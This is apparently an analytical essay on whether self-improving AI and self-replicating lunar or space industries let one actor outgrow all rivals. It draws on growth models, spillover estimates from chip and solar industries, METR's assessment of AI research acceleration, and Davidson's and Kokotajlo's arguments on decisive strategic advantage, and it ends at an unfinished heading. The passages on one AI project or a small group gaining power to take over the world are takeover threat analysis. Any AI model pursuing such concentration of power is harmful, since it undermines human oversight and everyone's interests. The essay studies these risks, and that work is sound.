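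A software loop multiplies researchers without adding chips, so its effect depends heavily on whether extra researchers can make up for scarce experiments. Suppose researchers and experiments start out equally important, and an AI company gets a thousand times as many researchers but no more computing power for experiments. If researchers substitute fairly easily for experiments (an elasticity of substitution of 1), effective research effort rises 32-fold. If the elasticity is only 0.5, effort cannot more than double, however many researchers the company adds.

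In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this elasticity from how AI companies' mix of staff and computing changed with relative prices. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. One difficulty is that useful experiments may have to grow along with the largest models. If they do, the same chips can run fewer useful experiments every year, and computing limits research much more than the raw totals suggest. Giving research teams random amounts of staff and computing could settle the matter, but it would be expensive. As a cheaper substitute, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

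Even with plenty of chips, some research has to happen in sequence. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds. AI researchers have the same problem, because each experiment contains steps that must wait for earlier ones. A million researchers are also useful only if they can avoid duplicating one another's work.

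In standard growth models, research goes as fast as the number of researchers permits. Trammell adds a limit on how many researchers can work usefully at once, which technology can raise, for instance through better simulators or ways of coordinating AI agents. If the limit rises as fast as the number of researchers, the usual results hold. If it rises more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, growth still explodes, but later. If it rises more slowly still, automation raises the growth rate, but the rate need not keep increasing. Trammell expects growth to explode eventually but says hardly anyone has studied how fast the limit rises.

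Ord is interested in the time a loop takes to go round once, which he calls the generation time. In AI this might be the months it takes to design and train a new model. A minimum generation time rules out infinite output, as in Roodman's step-by-step economy, but growth can still be superexponential. For example, let each generation add the square of its present level:

$$1 \to 2 \to 6 \to 42 \to 1{,}806$$

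Suppose each generation takes three months and A is three weeks ahead. When A reaches 1,806, B is still at 42, so A is 43 times as capable. Three weeks later B also reaches 1,806, and the two stay equal for the ten weeks until A's next generation. With continuous growth, A would have kept its lead the whole time. Here it leads for only three weeks per generation, though by a larger factor each time, and it benefits only if it can do something lasting in those weeks, such as claim a site or secure a supply of chips. With a lead of three months or more, A would always be at least one generation ahead. Ord concludes that self-improving AI makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely because it widens the gap between the leader and a rival a few months behind.

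### How much AI research had accelerated by late 2026

The best evidence that the loop has begun comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, had staff at the company for eleven weeks in the autumn of 2026, where they held about fifteen interviews with employees and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

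Outsiders cannot check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

The doubling doesn't give a reliable estimate of the feedback exponent *ε*, because the result depends on the period used. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. If Anthropic's computing power grew at that rate while its pace of progress rose 1.9-fold, then *ε* would be ln 1.9 / ln 3.3, or about 0.5. But if progress was steady between March 2024 and October 2025, the period METR uses for comparison, the same calculation gives an *ε* of zero, since the stock of chips was also growing quickly then. The jump looks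 more like the effect of a new tool than a smooth response to size. A single step up in speed gives A a temporary benefit, but the growth rate has to keep rising for the ratio between A and B to run away.

When METR included models from all developers, it found an acceleration of 1.4 times. The difference could mean that the leader is speeding up more than its rivals, but METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may instead have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to the tests.

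A July note by METR (2026) used the fact that Anthropic's staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If coding takes up half of research and the other half has not changed, the usual economic formula gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times as much research per person. METR concluded that standard models all imply more than a doubling, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. More output per researcher need not speed up progress proportionally, because experiments may be holding researchers up.

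A more direct test of that bottleneck would give AI models and human experts the same research tasks and the same coding agent, then compare how much experimental computing each group needed for equally good results. If the AI models needed less, they would ease the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu tried to measure. But even a steady improvement over time would not be enough to estimate a feedback exponent. That would require a trend across industrial size, and a way to separate the effect of AI's help from the effects of more chips and staff.

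METR reported no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) goes further in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and suggests that a naive extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away. That may be right, but the limits Trammell describes appear only when there are very many researchers, so their absence at twice the old speed is weak evidence that they wouldn't appear at a hundred times the old speed.

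### Earth's computers and the Moon's factories

Designs can be sent to the Moon by radio with a delay of about 1.3 seconds, so a lunar industry can use research done on Earth. It would rely mostly on that research for a long time. The NASA team's 100-tonne factory was designed to run on 1.7 megawatts, and it would have to double about 23 times to match humanity's present energy supply. If Earth and the Moon spend the same share of their energy on research, Earth will do most of the research until the Moon's energy supply matches its own.

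During those 23 doublings, A's growth rate hardly depends on the size of its lunar industry. Its three-week head start on the Moon brings no extra research, so research adds almost nothing to *ε*. The pace of research depends instead on how much computing A and B each have on Earth. If B has twice as much, B's factories could improve faster from the first day, even though A landed first. Research could begin to speed up with the size of the industry in space only later, with about 45 doublings left before the industry needed the Sun's full output. If A and B are still close at that point, 45 doublings are enough for a winner to emerge at an *ε* of 1/3 but not at 0.1.

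Orbital data centres, which are satellites that run AI chips on solar power, would bring computing into space sooner. SpaceX gave them as a main reason for buying the AI company xAI in February 2026, which put rockets and AI models under one owner. Such a company could launch satellites to add computing power, use that power to improve its designs, and launch more with the better designs.

Whether a factory on the Moon would strengthen that loop depends on where the chips come from. If the Moon supplies a satellite's panels, radiators and frame, and chips from Earth make up the remaining 5 percent of its mass, each launch from Earth supports far more data centre, but total computing still grows only as fast as the supply of chips. In Metzger and colleagues' plan, electronics are the last product the lunar industry makes entirely for itself. Until then, A's larger factory makes its research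 faster than B's only if A can also get more chips.

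## Whether the leader keeps the gains or rivals share them

If A's orders pay for a larger chip plant on Earth that also supplies B, chips become cheaper for both, and A gains no advantage over B. If A owned the plant and kept the chips, only A's growth would speed up.

Alfred Marshall's *Principles of Economics* (1890) distinguishes internal economies of scale, which depend on a business's own resources and management, from external economies, which depend on the general development of its industry. Increasing returns divide in the same way. External returns speed up everyone, so only internal returns, which stay with the actor whose growth produced them, widen a lead. A learning curve for a whole industry combines the two, so even a very steep one may be no help in predicting who wins.

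### Growth when part of the gain spills over

A simple way to add spillover to the growth equation is to let each actor's growth rate depend on its own size plus a fraction *σ* of its rival's:

$$g_A = k\,(Y_A + \sigma Y_B)^{\varepsilon} \qquad g_B = k\,(Y_B + \sigma Y_A)^{\varepsilon}$$

If *σ* is 1, both brackets contain the total size of the two industries, so A and B grow at the same rate and the split stays at 51 to 49 however fast they grow. If *σ* is 0, each industry's growth depends only on its own size, and the full divergence returns.

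At *σ* = 0.5, A's bracket starts at 51 + 24.5 = 75.5 and B's at 49 + 25.5 = 74.5. A is 4 percent larger than B, but its bracket is only 1.3 percent larger. With *ε* at 1/3, A's growth rate is less than half a percent higher than B's.

To see where this leads, let *r* be the natural logarithm of the size ratio. When the lead is small, the two brackets differ by a fraction (1 − *σ*)/(1 + *σ*) of *r*, and the growth rates differ by *ε* times that. So for each unit of log size (growth by a factor of 2.7), *r* rises by about *ε*(1 − *σ*)/(1 + *σ*) of its current value. After both industries have grown by a factor *G*,

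$$r \approx r_0\,G^{\,\varepsilon(1-\sigma)/(1+\sigma)}$$

A 51:49 start gives *r*₀ = 0.04. With *ε* = 1/3 and *σ* = 0.5, the exponent is 1/9, so billionfold growth multiplies *r* by ten, to 0.4. The size ratio is then *e*^0.4, or about 1.5 to 1, compared with 5,600 to 1 without spillover.

The approximation fails once the lead is large, so the table comes from solving the full equations. It gives the ratio, starting from 51:49, when A reaches a billion times the rivals' combined starting size.

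| Spillover *σ* | *ε* = 0.2 | *ε* = 1/3 | *ε* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10:1 | 5,600:1 | 80 million:1 |
| 0.1 | 3.3:1 | 120:1 | 7 million:1 |
| 0.3 | 1.5:1 | 4.6:1 | 49,000:1 |
| 0.5 | 1.2:1 | 1.5:1 | 360:1 |
| 0.8 | 1.07:1 | 1.09:1 | 1.5:1 |
| 1 | 1.04:1 | 1.04:1 | 1.04:1 |

At *ε* = 1/3, A has a near-monopoly without spillover, but a spillover of only 0.3 leaves B with 18 percent. If B picks up half of what A learns, A would need extremely strong feedback to keep pulling further ahead.

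Partial spillover slows the divergence but does not stop it. Once A is much larger than B, nearly all of B's learning comes from A, and B grows at *σ^ε* times A's rate. At *σ* = 0.5 and *ε* = 1/3, that is 79 percent of A's rate, no matter how small B becomes. The ratio of A to B keeps rising, by a factor of about 1.6 for every tenfold growth of A. An actor that starts twice as large as its rival would be about 44 times as large after the same billionfold growth.

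If *ε* is 1/3, two equal rivals that share everything each grow 26 percent faster than they would alone. If both stop sharing, A improves its chances of dominating B but grows about a fifth more slowly.

### What chip makers learn from one another

Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, estimated *σ* for makers of computer memory chips, using data on 32 firms and seven generations of chips between 1974 and 1992. Much of the learning in this industry is learning to make fewer defective chips. A factory may throw away 90 percent of its output early in a product's life, and with experience that share can fall below 10 percent.

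Irwin and Klenow treated a firm's experience as its own cumulative output plus a fraction of everyone else's, the same form as the bracketed terms above. The fraction averaged 0.28 for other firms in the same country and 0.32 for firms abroad. A firm learned about three times as much from making a chip as from a rival making one, and national borders made no clear difference. Costs fell by about 20 percent with each doubling of experience, which converts to an *ε* of 0.32. If a self-replicating industry had the same learning rate and spillovers as the memory chip industry, a 51:49 lead would grow to about 4.6:1 after a billionfold expansion.

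Having more rivals also limits how far a leader can pull ahead. Memory chip firms typically faced competitors whose combined output was more than three times their own, so they learned more from the rest of the world's production than from their own. With ten equal rivals instead of two and the same *σ* of 0.3, a 4 percent lead over any one of them would reach only about 1.2 to 1.

These estimates are uncertain, partly because Irwin and Klenow had no data on costs and had to infer them from prices and market shares. Their first method gave spillover estimates from 0.04 to more than 2, with very wide margins of error. Their more precise estimates depend on a further assumption about how firms' costs fall, and they overstate spillovers if that assumption is wrong.

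A leader can also lose its advantage in experience when the product changes. Irwin and Klenow found that experience with one generation of memory chips helped firms make the next in only two of the seven generations. Gruber (1998), in *Learning by Doing and Spillovers*, studied another type of memory chip and also found that firms learn mostly from their own production, but that learning carried over from each generation to the next. If lunar machines change as completely as memory chips did in the first study, A may have to rebuild its lead with every redesign.

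More recent work finds larger spillovers between countries. *Industrial policy in the global semiconductor sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2026) traces them to technology transfers and to customers and equipment suppliers, who carry knowledge from one chip manufacturer to another. Manufacturers who start later can therefore enter the market at a low price, according to Goldberg's presentation of the research, *Industrial Policy in Chips* (2025). Goldberg and colleagues stress that firms choose to share this knowledge and could withhold it from particular countries.

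So *σ* is partly a policy choice. The chip industry's figure comes from companies that wanted to sell to the whole world, and a government trying to dominate space might behave very differently. But A cannot fully control what B learns while both buy from the same suppliers. To gain that control, A would first have to make its own equipment, which is another reason closure matters.

### Could one country keep enough to outgrow the world?

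Davidson's Superexponential Growth Argument, in Forethought's essay on national economies, applies hyperbolic growth to countries whose AI can do all human mental and physical work. These countries can use their output to create more labour, and Davidson argues that the largest economy would eventually produce more than 99 percent of world output. He also considers four objections.

Trade is the first. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it tried to grow alone, other countries could trade with one another and outgrow it. In the spillover equation, free trade brings *σ* close to 1 inside a bloc, so its members behave like one large actor, much as B and C did when they merged. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to be sure of pulling away from the rest.

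A single country could come to produce more than half of world output. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Davidson estimates that a comparable change would take the United States to about 70 percent. (The US share, about a quarter, cannot rise eightfold, but multiplying its odds of 1 to 3 by eight gives 8 to 3, or 73 percent.) The United States and its allies already produce more than half. In a two-actor space race, a leader with 51 percent would have enough, but with several actors of similar size, the first to lead would usually have well under half.

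The next objection is that no country can make everything it needs. Advanced chips, for example, depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML and on manufacturing steps in many other countries. Davidson replies that cutting off trade would hurt everyone. If all economies shrank to a third of their size, a country with 60 percent of world output would still have 60 percent. The leader could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get terms that protect its lead. When economies double in weeks, it might accept a few weeks of slower growth in exchange for lasting dominance.

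This reply assumes that both sides lose the same proportion, which need not be true. If the leader's 60 fell by two-thirds and its rivals' 40 by half, each side would have 20 and the lead would be gone. Young space industries that still import their chips would be especially vulnerable.

Davidson finds the third objection, technological diffusion, the most convincing. Countries behind the frontier can copy what the leader had to discover, which helped Japan and China grow much faster than the United States for decades. In AI, the Chinese company DeepSeek drew on American training techniques for its R1 model. OpenAI made its o1 model easier to reproduce just by publishing a graph of how performance improved with computing power. Rivals can also copy hardware, for example by buying a robot and taking it apart.

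The leader's own companies would have strong reasons to spread its technology. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so an American AI company could earn a great deal by showing German workers how to build advanced robots in German factories. Those robots would then build more robots in Germany. If several AI companies competed for the work, the German factory owners might keep most of the profit. To prevent this, the US government would have to forbid many such deals, leaving the country poorer in return for a larger share of the world economy.

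Davidson thinks the leading AI country could probably outgrow the world, but only if its government made a large, coordinated effort, and Davidson is unsure whether it would. A small group that had seized power might make such an effort, or a bloc of allies might extend today's export controls on AI chips.

A company would find it easier to keep its technology to itself, because it can decline to sell, but it would start much smaller. In Davidson's example, a company with a monopoly on advanced AI builds up $1 trillion of physical capital and then has nine months before rivals catch up in AI. To overtake the world's $400 trillion in that time, its capital would have to double every month. Davidson considers this unlikely but possible. A company that owned the only large factory on the Moon would not start behind its rivals in space, although it might still depend on Earth for chips.

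The spillover equation understates diffusion in one respect, because it lets the leader learn as much from each unit of its rival's industry as the rival learns from the leader's. If B knows nothing that A doesn't already know, A has nothing to copy. A's growth then depends on *Y*_A alone, while B's still depends on *Y*_B + *σY*_A. B grows faster whenever its bracket is the larger one, which happens if

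$$\frac{Y_A}{Y_B} < \frac{1}{1-\sigma}$$

At *σ* = 0.3, any lead below 1.43 to 1 shrinks, and any lead above it widens. At *σ* = 0.5, the threshold is 2 to 1. A's 51:49 lead would shrink in both cases, even though both industries have increasing returns. If B then edged ahead, A could copy B, and the two would stay close. One-way copying therefore protects rivals in a close race but does not stop a large lead from widening.

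The last objection is that forming a bloc would set a precedent. If 100 people each controlled 1 percent of the economy, 51 of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, followed by 14 of the 26, and so on until two people were left. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc.

Davidson replies that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, that its members might use AI to make binding commitments, or that they might take the risk. A national government could also stop part of its own economy from breaking away. The limited room for growth weakens the objection further. At *ε* = 1/3, each round takes about 24 doublings, so a one-megawatt factory could go through only about three rounds before it used the Sun's entire output. Someone who expected to survive all three would have little reason to fear the precedent.

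### Whether copying keeps pace with growth

Diffusion protects B only if it happens quickly enough. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, considered a future in which AI makes progress resemble the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo estimated at least a 30 percent chance that one AI project would become able to take over the world in such a future.

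The argument uses a simple model of secrecy in which each project can use all published discoveries plus those it has kept to itself. Suppose the world publishes 1,000 discoveries a year, while project A keeps another 20 secret and project B keeps another 10 secret. A's lead over B grows every year, although A makes only a tiny part of the world's discoveries. In this model, contrary to a common objection, a leader can pull further ahead without innovating faster than everyone else combined.

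Kokotajlo argues that at some points in the past 300 years, a country with a 30-year lead over all others could have conquered the world. If progress were 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of about four months to three years might be enough. But leaks and spying would not speed up as much, because people and institutions would still work at human speed. Soviet spies were inside the Manhattan Project, yet the Soviet Union did not test its own bomb until four years after the United States did. Britain failed to keep its industrial machinery secret, but Kokotajlo thinks an AI project would leak much less than a whole economy.

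The effect of a fixed delay is easy to add to the spillover equation. If B learns about A's designs after a delay *D*, while A doubles every *T*, B is learning from an industry that was 2^(*D*/*T*) times smaller. The effective spillover is therefore

$$\sigma_{\text{eff}} = \sigma\,2^{-D/T}$$

If *σ* is 0.3 and copying takes six months, the effective spillover is 0.21 when A doubles once a year and 0.00004 when A doubles every two weeks. At the faster rate, B gains almost nothing from A. Diffusion could therefore keep a race close at first but no longer do so as growth accelerates.

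Whether *D* stays fixed depends mainly on who does the copying. Human engineers may need months to understand a new machine. If B also has capable AI systems, they could work much faster, and they would have a finished machine to examine, which A's designers did not. If both sides had equally good systems, it is hard to see why AI would speed up invention more than imitation. The argument that human speed limits copying is therefore strongest when A is also far ahead in AI. Even then, B would benefit from the knowledge if it arrived only a few of A's doublings late, rather than years late.

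Kokotajlo later withdrew part of the 2019 argument, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, because it had treated a lead in ideas as a lead in time. Suppose the leader has 100 secret ideas and everyone discovers 100 ideas a year. The leader is then a year ahead. If everyone starts to discover 1,000 a year, the same 100 ideas give a lead of only about five weeks, and the leader would have to keep 1,000 ideas secret to stay a year ahead.

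If rivals keep all their ideas secret, the follower stays the same length of time behind the leader, as with A and B without spillover. The *Review* compares such rivals to identical cars accelerating onto a highway, one three seconds behind the other. If the leader instead gets 90 percent of its new ideas from public research, it is like a car that gets most of its acceleration from a wind that pushes both cars equally. The distance between the cars then grows only slightly, and the time gap shrinks greatly.

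A's three-week head start also shrinks in the spillover equation. With *ε* = 1/3 and *σ* = 0.5, the ratio of A's size to B's rises from 1.04 to about 1.5 after the billionfold growth. But A's doubling time falls from a year to about seven hours, so B ends up only about four hours behind.

Kokotajlo still holds that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be decisive if the world were changing fast enough, and that leads of this length are fairly common. The *Review* retracts only the claim that such a lead would probably last when progress is spread across many projects. Kokotajlo thinks it would probably be enough for a single company to do 30 percent of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years.

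Given the retraction, the source of A's progress matters more than its secrecy alone. If A's lunar industry took nearly all its designs from research on Earth, and most of that research was also open to B, A's time lead would shrink as the research sped up. The lead could stop shrinking only once most of A's progress came from its own discoveries.

### The RAND model of two competing blocs

Sytsma's model puts diffusion and feedback into one set of equations. It follows three gaps between a leader and a follower: the quality of their technology (Δ*x*), how widely they use AI in production (Δ*z*), and the hardware they have to run it (Δ*h*). Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so zero means equality. Once the leader's initial advantages have faded, the gaps change as follows:

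$$\frac{d\,\Delta x}{dt} = \lambda_x\,\Delta x + \beta\,\min(\Delta z, \Delta h)$$

$$\frac{d\,\Delta z}{dt} = \rho\,\Delta x + \lambda_z\,\Delta z - \tau\,\max(0,\ \Delta z - \Delta h)$$

$$\frac{d\,\Delta h}{dt} = \mu\,\Delta y + \lambda_h\,\Delta h$$

Each *λ* describes a gap's effect on itself. It is negative if the follower catches up by copying and investing, and a value of −0.14 a year closes half the gap in five years. The other terms connect the gaps. Using AI widely teaches the leader how to improve it (*β*), and better AI leads to wider use (*ρ*). The leader also spends part of its extra income, Δ*y*, on hardware (*μ*). The term with *τ* slows the spread of AI when hardware runs short. (Some of these letters had other meanings in earlier equations.)

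When there is enough hardware and both technology and use tend to converge by themselves, the gaps grow if

$$\beta\rho > \lambda_x\lambda_z$$

Using a technology produces learning, which leads to more use. If this loop is stronger than the follower's catch-up, the leader can pull away even though its technology is steadily leaking to the follower.

For example, if both decay rates are −0.14, the right side is 0.0196. If *β* and *ρ* are both 0.15, their product is 0.0225 and the gaps grow. If both are 0.10, the product is 0.01 and the gaps close.

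Even when the gaps grow, they grow very slowly. If the leader starts about 5 percent ahead in both technology and use, and investment responds quickly, its income is 1.11 times the follower's. With *β* and *ρ* at 0.15, both gaps grow by 1 percent a year (0.15 − 0.14), and the income ratio reaches 1.13 after 20 years. With both at 0.10, the gaps shrink and the ratio falls to 1.05 over the same period. The leader in the first case has what Sytsma calls a decisive economic advantage, but it would take about 380 years to become a hundred times richer than its rival.

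Sytsma also ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen parameters and counted how often the income gap between the blocs reached a hundredfold within 20 years. The simulations covered head starts of three months to two years and both fast and slow investment. The blocs converged in about a fifth of them. The share reaching a hundredfold gap ranged from roughly 40 percent for a three-month head start with slow investment to roughly 60 percent for a two-year head start with fast investment. A longer head start hardly changed how often the blocs diverged, but it made extreme gaps more common.

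Of the 2,024 simulations that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had a positive *λ_x*, which means better AI directly speeds up further AI progress. Another 80 reached it by reinvesting income in hardware, and only two through the loop between use and learning alone. In Sytsma's summary, the median time was about 10 years with self-improving AI and 14.5 years without it.

These percentages largely follow from the ranges Sytsma chose, so they should not be read as probabilities. *λ_x* could fall anywhere between −0.30 and 0.50, so five-eighths of the draws had self-improving AI from the start. The upper limit assumes that automation makes software progress four times as fast, that half of software progress matters for technology in general, and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader. There are no data for *β* and *ρ*, which could fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With *λ_x* at −0.15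 and *λ_z* in the middle of its range, a random pair of *β* and *ρ* values passes the test for divergence about 85 percent of the time. If both were instead drawn from between 0 and 0.15, no pair would pass.

The hardware route is the closest to a self-replicating industry. When hardware limits the use of AI and investment responds quickly, one way for the gaps to grow is

$$\beta\mu > \lambda_x(\lambda_h + \mu)$$

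If technology gaps decay at 14 percent a year, hardware gaps decay at 20 percent, and *μ* is 0.05, the leader keeps its advantage only when *β* is above 0.42. Running more hardware must improve the leader's technology substantially, or the follower will catch up faster than the leader can extend its lead.

Sytsma also tested what a follower could do after the leader's income reached five times the follower's. The stronger of two policies restricted the leader's hardware, slowed its research and weakened its learning. At full strength, it prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 percent of the cases without self-improving AI, but in only 12 percent of the cases with it. Acting early generally worked better than acting forcefully later. But the follower would need a way to restrict the leader, such as control over its suppliers, and a leader with full closure would have no suppliers.

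The model has only two blocs, so it leaves out the alliances that are central to Davidson's argument. It also has no explicit trade in goods or technology, and uses decay rates to represent all forms of catch-up. Because its equations are linear, a 1 percent lead and a tenfold lead either both grow or both shrink under the same parameters. With one-way copying, by contrast, small leads shrink while large ones grow. Sytsma notes that if catch-up became stronger as the gap widened, the leader's advantage could settle at a very large but finite size.

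The model isn't calibrated to space. Sytsma based the decay rate for AI use on how quickly people adopted smartphones, and the rate for hardware on how long chip plants and data centres take to build. Such rates may be far too slow to matter in a fast industrial race. A factory that doubled every three weeks would go from one megawatt to the Sun's full output in about four years, while a gap takes five years to halve at a decay rate of −0.14.

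## What launch and earlier industries show

Nobody has built a self-replicating industry, so the argument hasn't been tested directly. The nearest evidence comes from ordinary markets where large producers had an advantage over small ones. A few firms came to dominate cars, tyres and televisions. But in solar panels, the early leaders lost their lead even though costs fell steeply as producers gained experience.

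### Why larger firms do more research

Suppose it would cost $100,000 to develop a machine that cuts the cost of making a tyre by $1. A firm that makes a million tyres a year would save $1 million a year, so it would pay for the research. A firm that makes 10,000 would save only $10,000 a year, so it probably wouldn't. Klepper (1996), in *Entry, Exit, Growth, and Innovation over the Product Life Cycle*, used this difference to build a theory of how industries mature.

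Buenstorf and Klepper, in *Submarket Dynamics and Innovation*, describe a later version of the model. Simplified slightly, a firm's profit in a given year is

$$\Pi = \left[\,p - c + s(r)\,\right](q + \Delta q) - r - m(\Delta q)$$

Here *p* is the market price and *c* is the production cost that all firms share. A firm that spends *r* on research lowers its own cost by *s*(*r*) on every unit it makes. It made *q* units last year and adds Δ*q* this year, which costs it *m*(Δ*q*). The faster a firm expands, the more each extra unit of growth costs, because it has to find customers, hire workers and install machines. (Some of these letters had other meanings earlier.)

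Firms can copy all of last year's improvements for free, so the advantage from each year's research lasts only a year. The larger firm still stays ahead because it does more research every year.

Suppose one firm makes 100,000 tyres a year and another makes 50,000. Research saves the larger firm $1 a tyre and the smaller one 50 cents, and costs each firm half of what it saves. Each firm adds 10,000 tyres a year for every dollar by which the price exceeds its production cost.

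| Market price | Larger firm's growth | Smaller firm's growth |
|---|---|---|
| $1.00 above the shared cost | 20% | 30% |
| 20 cents below it | 8% | 6% |
| 40 cents below it | 6% | loses money and leaves |

When prices are high, the cost of expanding quickly holds the larger firm back, and the smaller one grows faster in percentage terms. As both expand, the price falls until only the firm with the larger research savings can make a profit. That firm ends up with the whole market, even though its growth has slowed from 20 to 6 percent a year.

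Klepper's theory therefore explains how a leader can become dominant without its growth accelerating. The leader wins because its expansion lowers the price its rival receives. Two lunar industries that build mainly for themselves would have no shared price, so B could keep growing even if its costs were higher than A's.

### Cars, tyres and televisions

In *Entry and Entrants in Innovative New Industries*, Klepper traced every firm that entered several American industries. In each industry, the number of firms rose quickly and then collapsed in what economists call a shakeout.

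| US industry | Firms at the peak | Firms after the shakeout | Leading firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 272 | 9 | Ford, GM and Chrysler, with over 80% of the market in 1930 |
| Tyres | 278 | 43 | Goodyear, Uniroyal, Goodrich and Firestone, with over 70% in 1930 |
| Televisions | 105 | 21 | RCA, Zenith and GE |

The number of tyre makers fell from 278 in 1922 to 122 in 1929 while the industry's output grew strongly, so falling demand does not explain the shakeout.

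Early entrants were much more likely to become leaders. Of the 105 firms that started making tyres between 1901 and 1911, 11 became leaders, compared with 5 of the 406 that entered between 1912 and 1925. In televisions, 7 of the 72 firms that entered by 1948 became leaders, compared with 1 of the 84 that entered later. The leaders also produced most of the major innovations in American televisions. Klepper counted 24 between 1946 and 1979 and credited only one and a half to firms outside the leading group.

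But early firms were often better firms too. The most successful television makers had previously made radios, and a firm's size and experience in radio helped predict how long it would survive in televisions. Some of the early firms' advantage therefore came from skill, which would have helped them even if they had entered later.

Even in these industries, several firms survived, and the first leaders often lost their lead. Locomobile and Olds Motor Works were early leaders in cars, but Ford, Buick, Dodge and Chevrolet rose later. In semiconductors, GE and RCA led the early industry, and Intel, AMD and Micron later rose to the top ten. Many of the later leaders were spinoffs, founded by people who had left an established firm. Klepper thought spinoffs came from good ideas that the parent firm had failed to recognise, and he told managers that their greatest threat was from within. Even if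 machines ran a lunar factory, its designers on Earth could still leave and start a rival.

A major change in design may not help newcomers either. The cord tyre, a longer-lasting design, grew from 10 percent of tyre sales in 1917 to almost the whole market by 1925. Between 1917 and 1922, 249 firms entered the industry, but more than half of them lasted less than five years. Buenstorf and Klepper argue that established firms could sell the new tyre to their existing customers, which gave them enough volume to justify more research on it. In memory chips, by contrast, a new generation often wiped out the advantage the leader had gained from experience. A's lead on the Moon would be more likely to survive a redesign if it came from having more factories rather than more practice with the old machines.

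*The Life-Cycle of a Competitive Industry* (Jovanovic and MacDonald, 1994) instead attributes the tyre shakeout to the Banbury mixer, a machine for mixing rubber with chemicals that made larger factories more economical. An outside supplier patented it in 1916 and sold it to the whole industry. If this explanation is right, the shakeout resulted from a single increase in the best size for a factory. A firm that had reached that size would gain little from growing further, much as a lunar factory gains little once it is far above its minimum size.

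Klepper chose these industries because they were extreme cases. *Industry Shakeouts after an Innovation Breakthrough* (2024) looked for shakeouts across the whole US economy and found that most breakthroughs did not lead to one. This is probably because most breakthroughs occur in industries with low returns to scale and modest learning curves. Specialised products can also keep an industry divided among many firms. The number of American laser producers rose for 35 years, partly because different users needed different lasers, and then began to fall.

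### How the early leaders in solar panels lost

Solar panels had a learning curve steep enough for a runaway lead. According to *Charge Carrier Dynamics of Methylammonium Lead-Iodide Perovskite Solar Cells* (2016), their prices fell by about 20 percent with each doubling of cumulative production over 35 years. Memory chips had about the same learning rate (*ε* = 0.32). If a single producer had kept all of that learning to itself, a 51:49 lead would have become a 99 percent share after about 25 doublings.

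American companies led at first. ARCO Solar, owned by an oil company, opened the first factory able to make more than a megawatt of solar panels a year and was for a time the world's largest producer. It never made a profit, and its owner sold it to the German company Siemens in 1990. Japan then became the largest producer, led by Sharp. By 2006 a German start-up, Q-Cells, was second only to Sharp.

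Neither country kept its position. Semiconductor Digest's *Explosive growth reshuffles Top 10 solar ranking* reported that Japan's share of the solar cell market had fallen from 50 percent to about 20 percent in a few years. Chinese output at least doubled every year for seven years, according to Roney (2011). In 2010, China made about 11,000 megawatts of cells, compared with 2,200 in Japan, 2,000 in Germany and 1,100 in the United States. Growth of at least 128-fold over seven years implies that China made no more than about 86 megawatts in 2003.

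Q-Cells went bankrupt in 2012. China now has around 80 percent of the world market for finished panels, according to *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026).

The leaders in solar panels did not build a runaway lead because they could not keep the gains from their growth to themselves. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) describes how know-how can pass between countries through equipment makers, joint ventures, licences and employees who change jobs. Western and Chinese solar firms exchanged knowledge in the early 2000s, before the Chinese firms took the lead. Panel prices have also been similar in most countries, as one would expect if producers everywhere benefited from the same learning.

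Under the ratio formulas, with an *ε* of 0.32 and no spillover, an industry one-tenth the size of the leader would need to be about 2.1 times as efficient to keep up. If it shares all of the leader's learning, any lasting advantage in efficiency or investment is enough for it to overtake the leader.

Chinese producers had such an advantage, partly because of subsidies. *Ray of Hope?* (Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues, 2025) examines solar policies in Chinese cities from 2004 to 2020 and finds that subsidies for production and innovation worked better than subsidies for buying panels. In its model, local policies account for 40 to 50 percent of the changes in solar innovation, prices and revenues.

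Foreign demand also helped China's solar industry grow. IGCC's *How Solar Developed from the Bottom Up in China* explains that until 2009 the industry mostly made panels for export, with support from local governments. When European governments cut their subsidies for installing panels after the financial crisis, China's central government created a domestic market to save the industry. European governments had subsidized panels to support their own energy policies, but this also helped their manufacturers' Chinese competitors grow.

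In the solar industry, learning removed the protection that size would have given the early leaders, and China, which invested fastest, took most of the market. China's lead may be safer than theirs was. *The structure of technological learning* warns that limits on joint ventures, equipment exports and migration could split the world into regions that learn separately. Each region would then benefit mainly from its own production, which would favour the largest producer.

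### SpaceX and the market for launch

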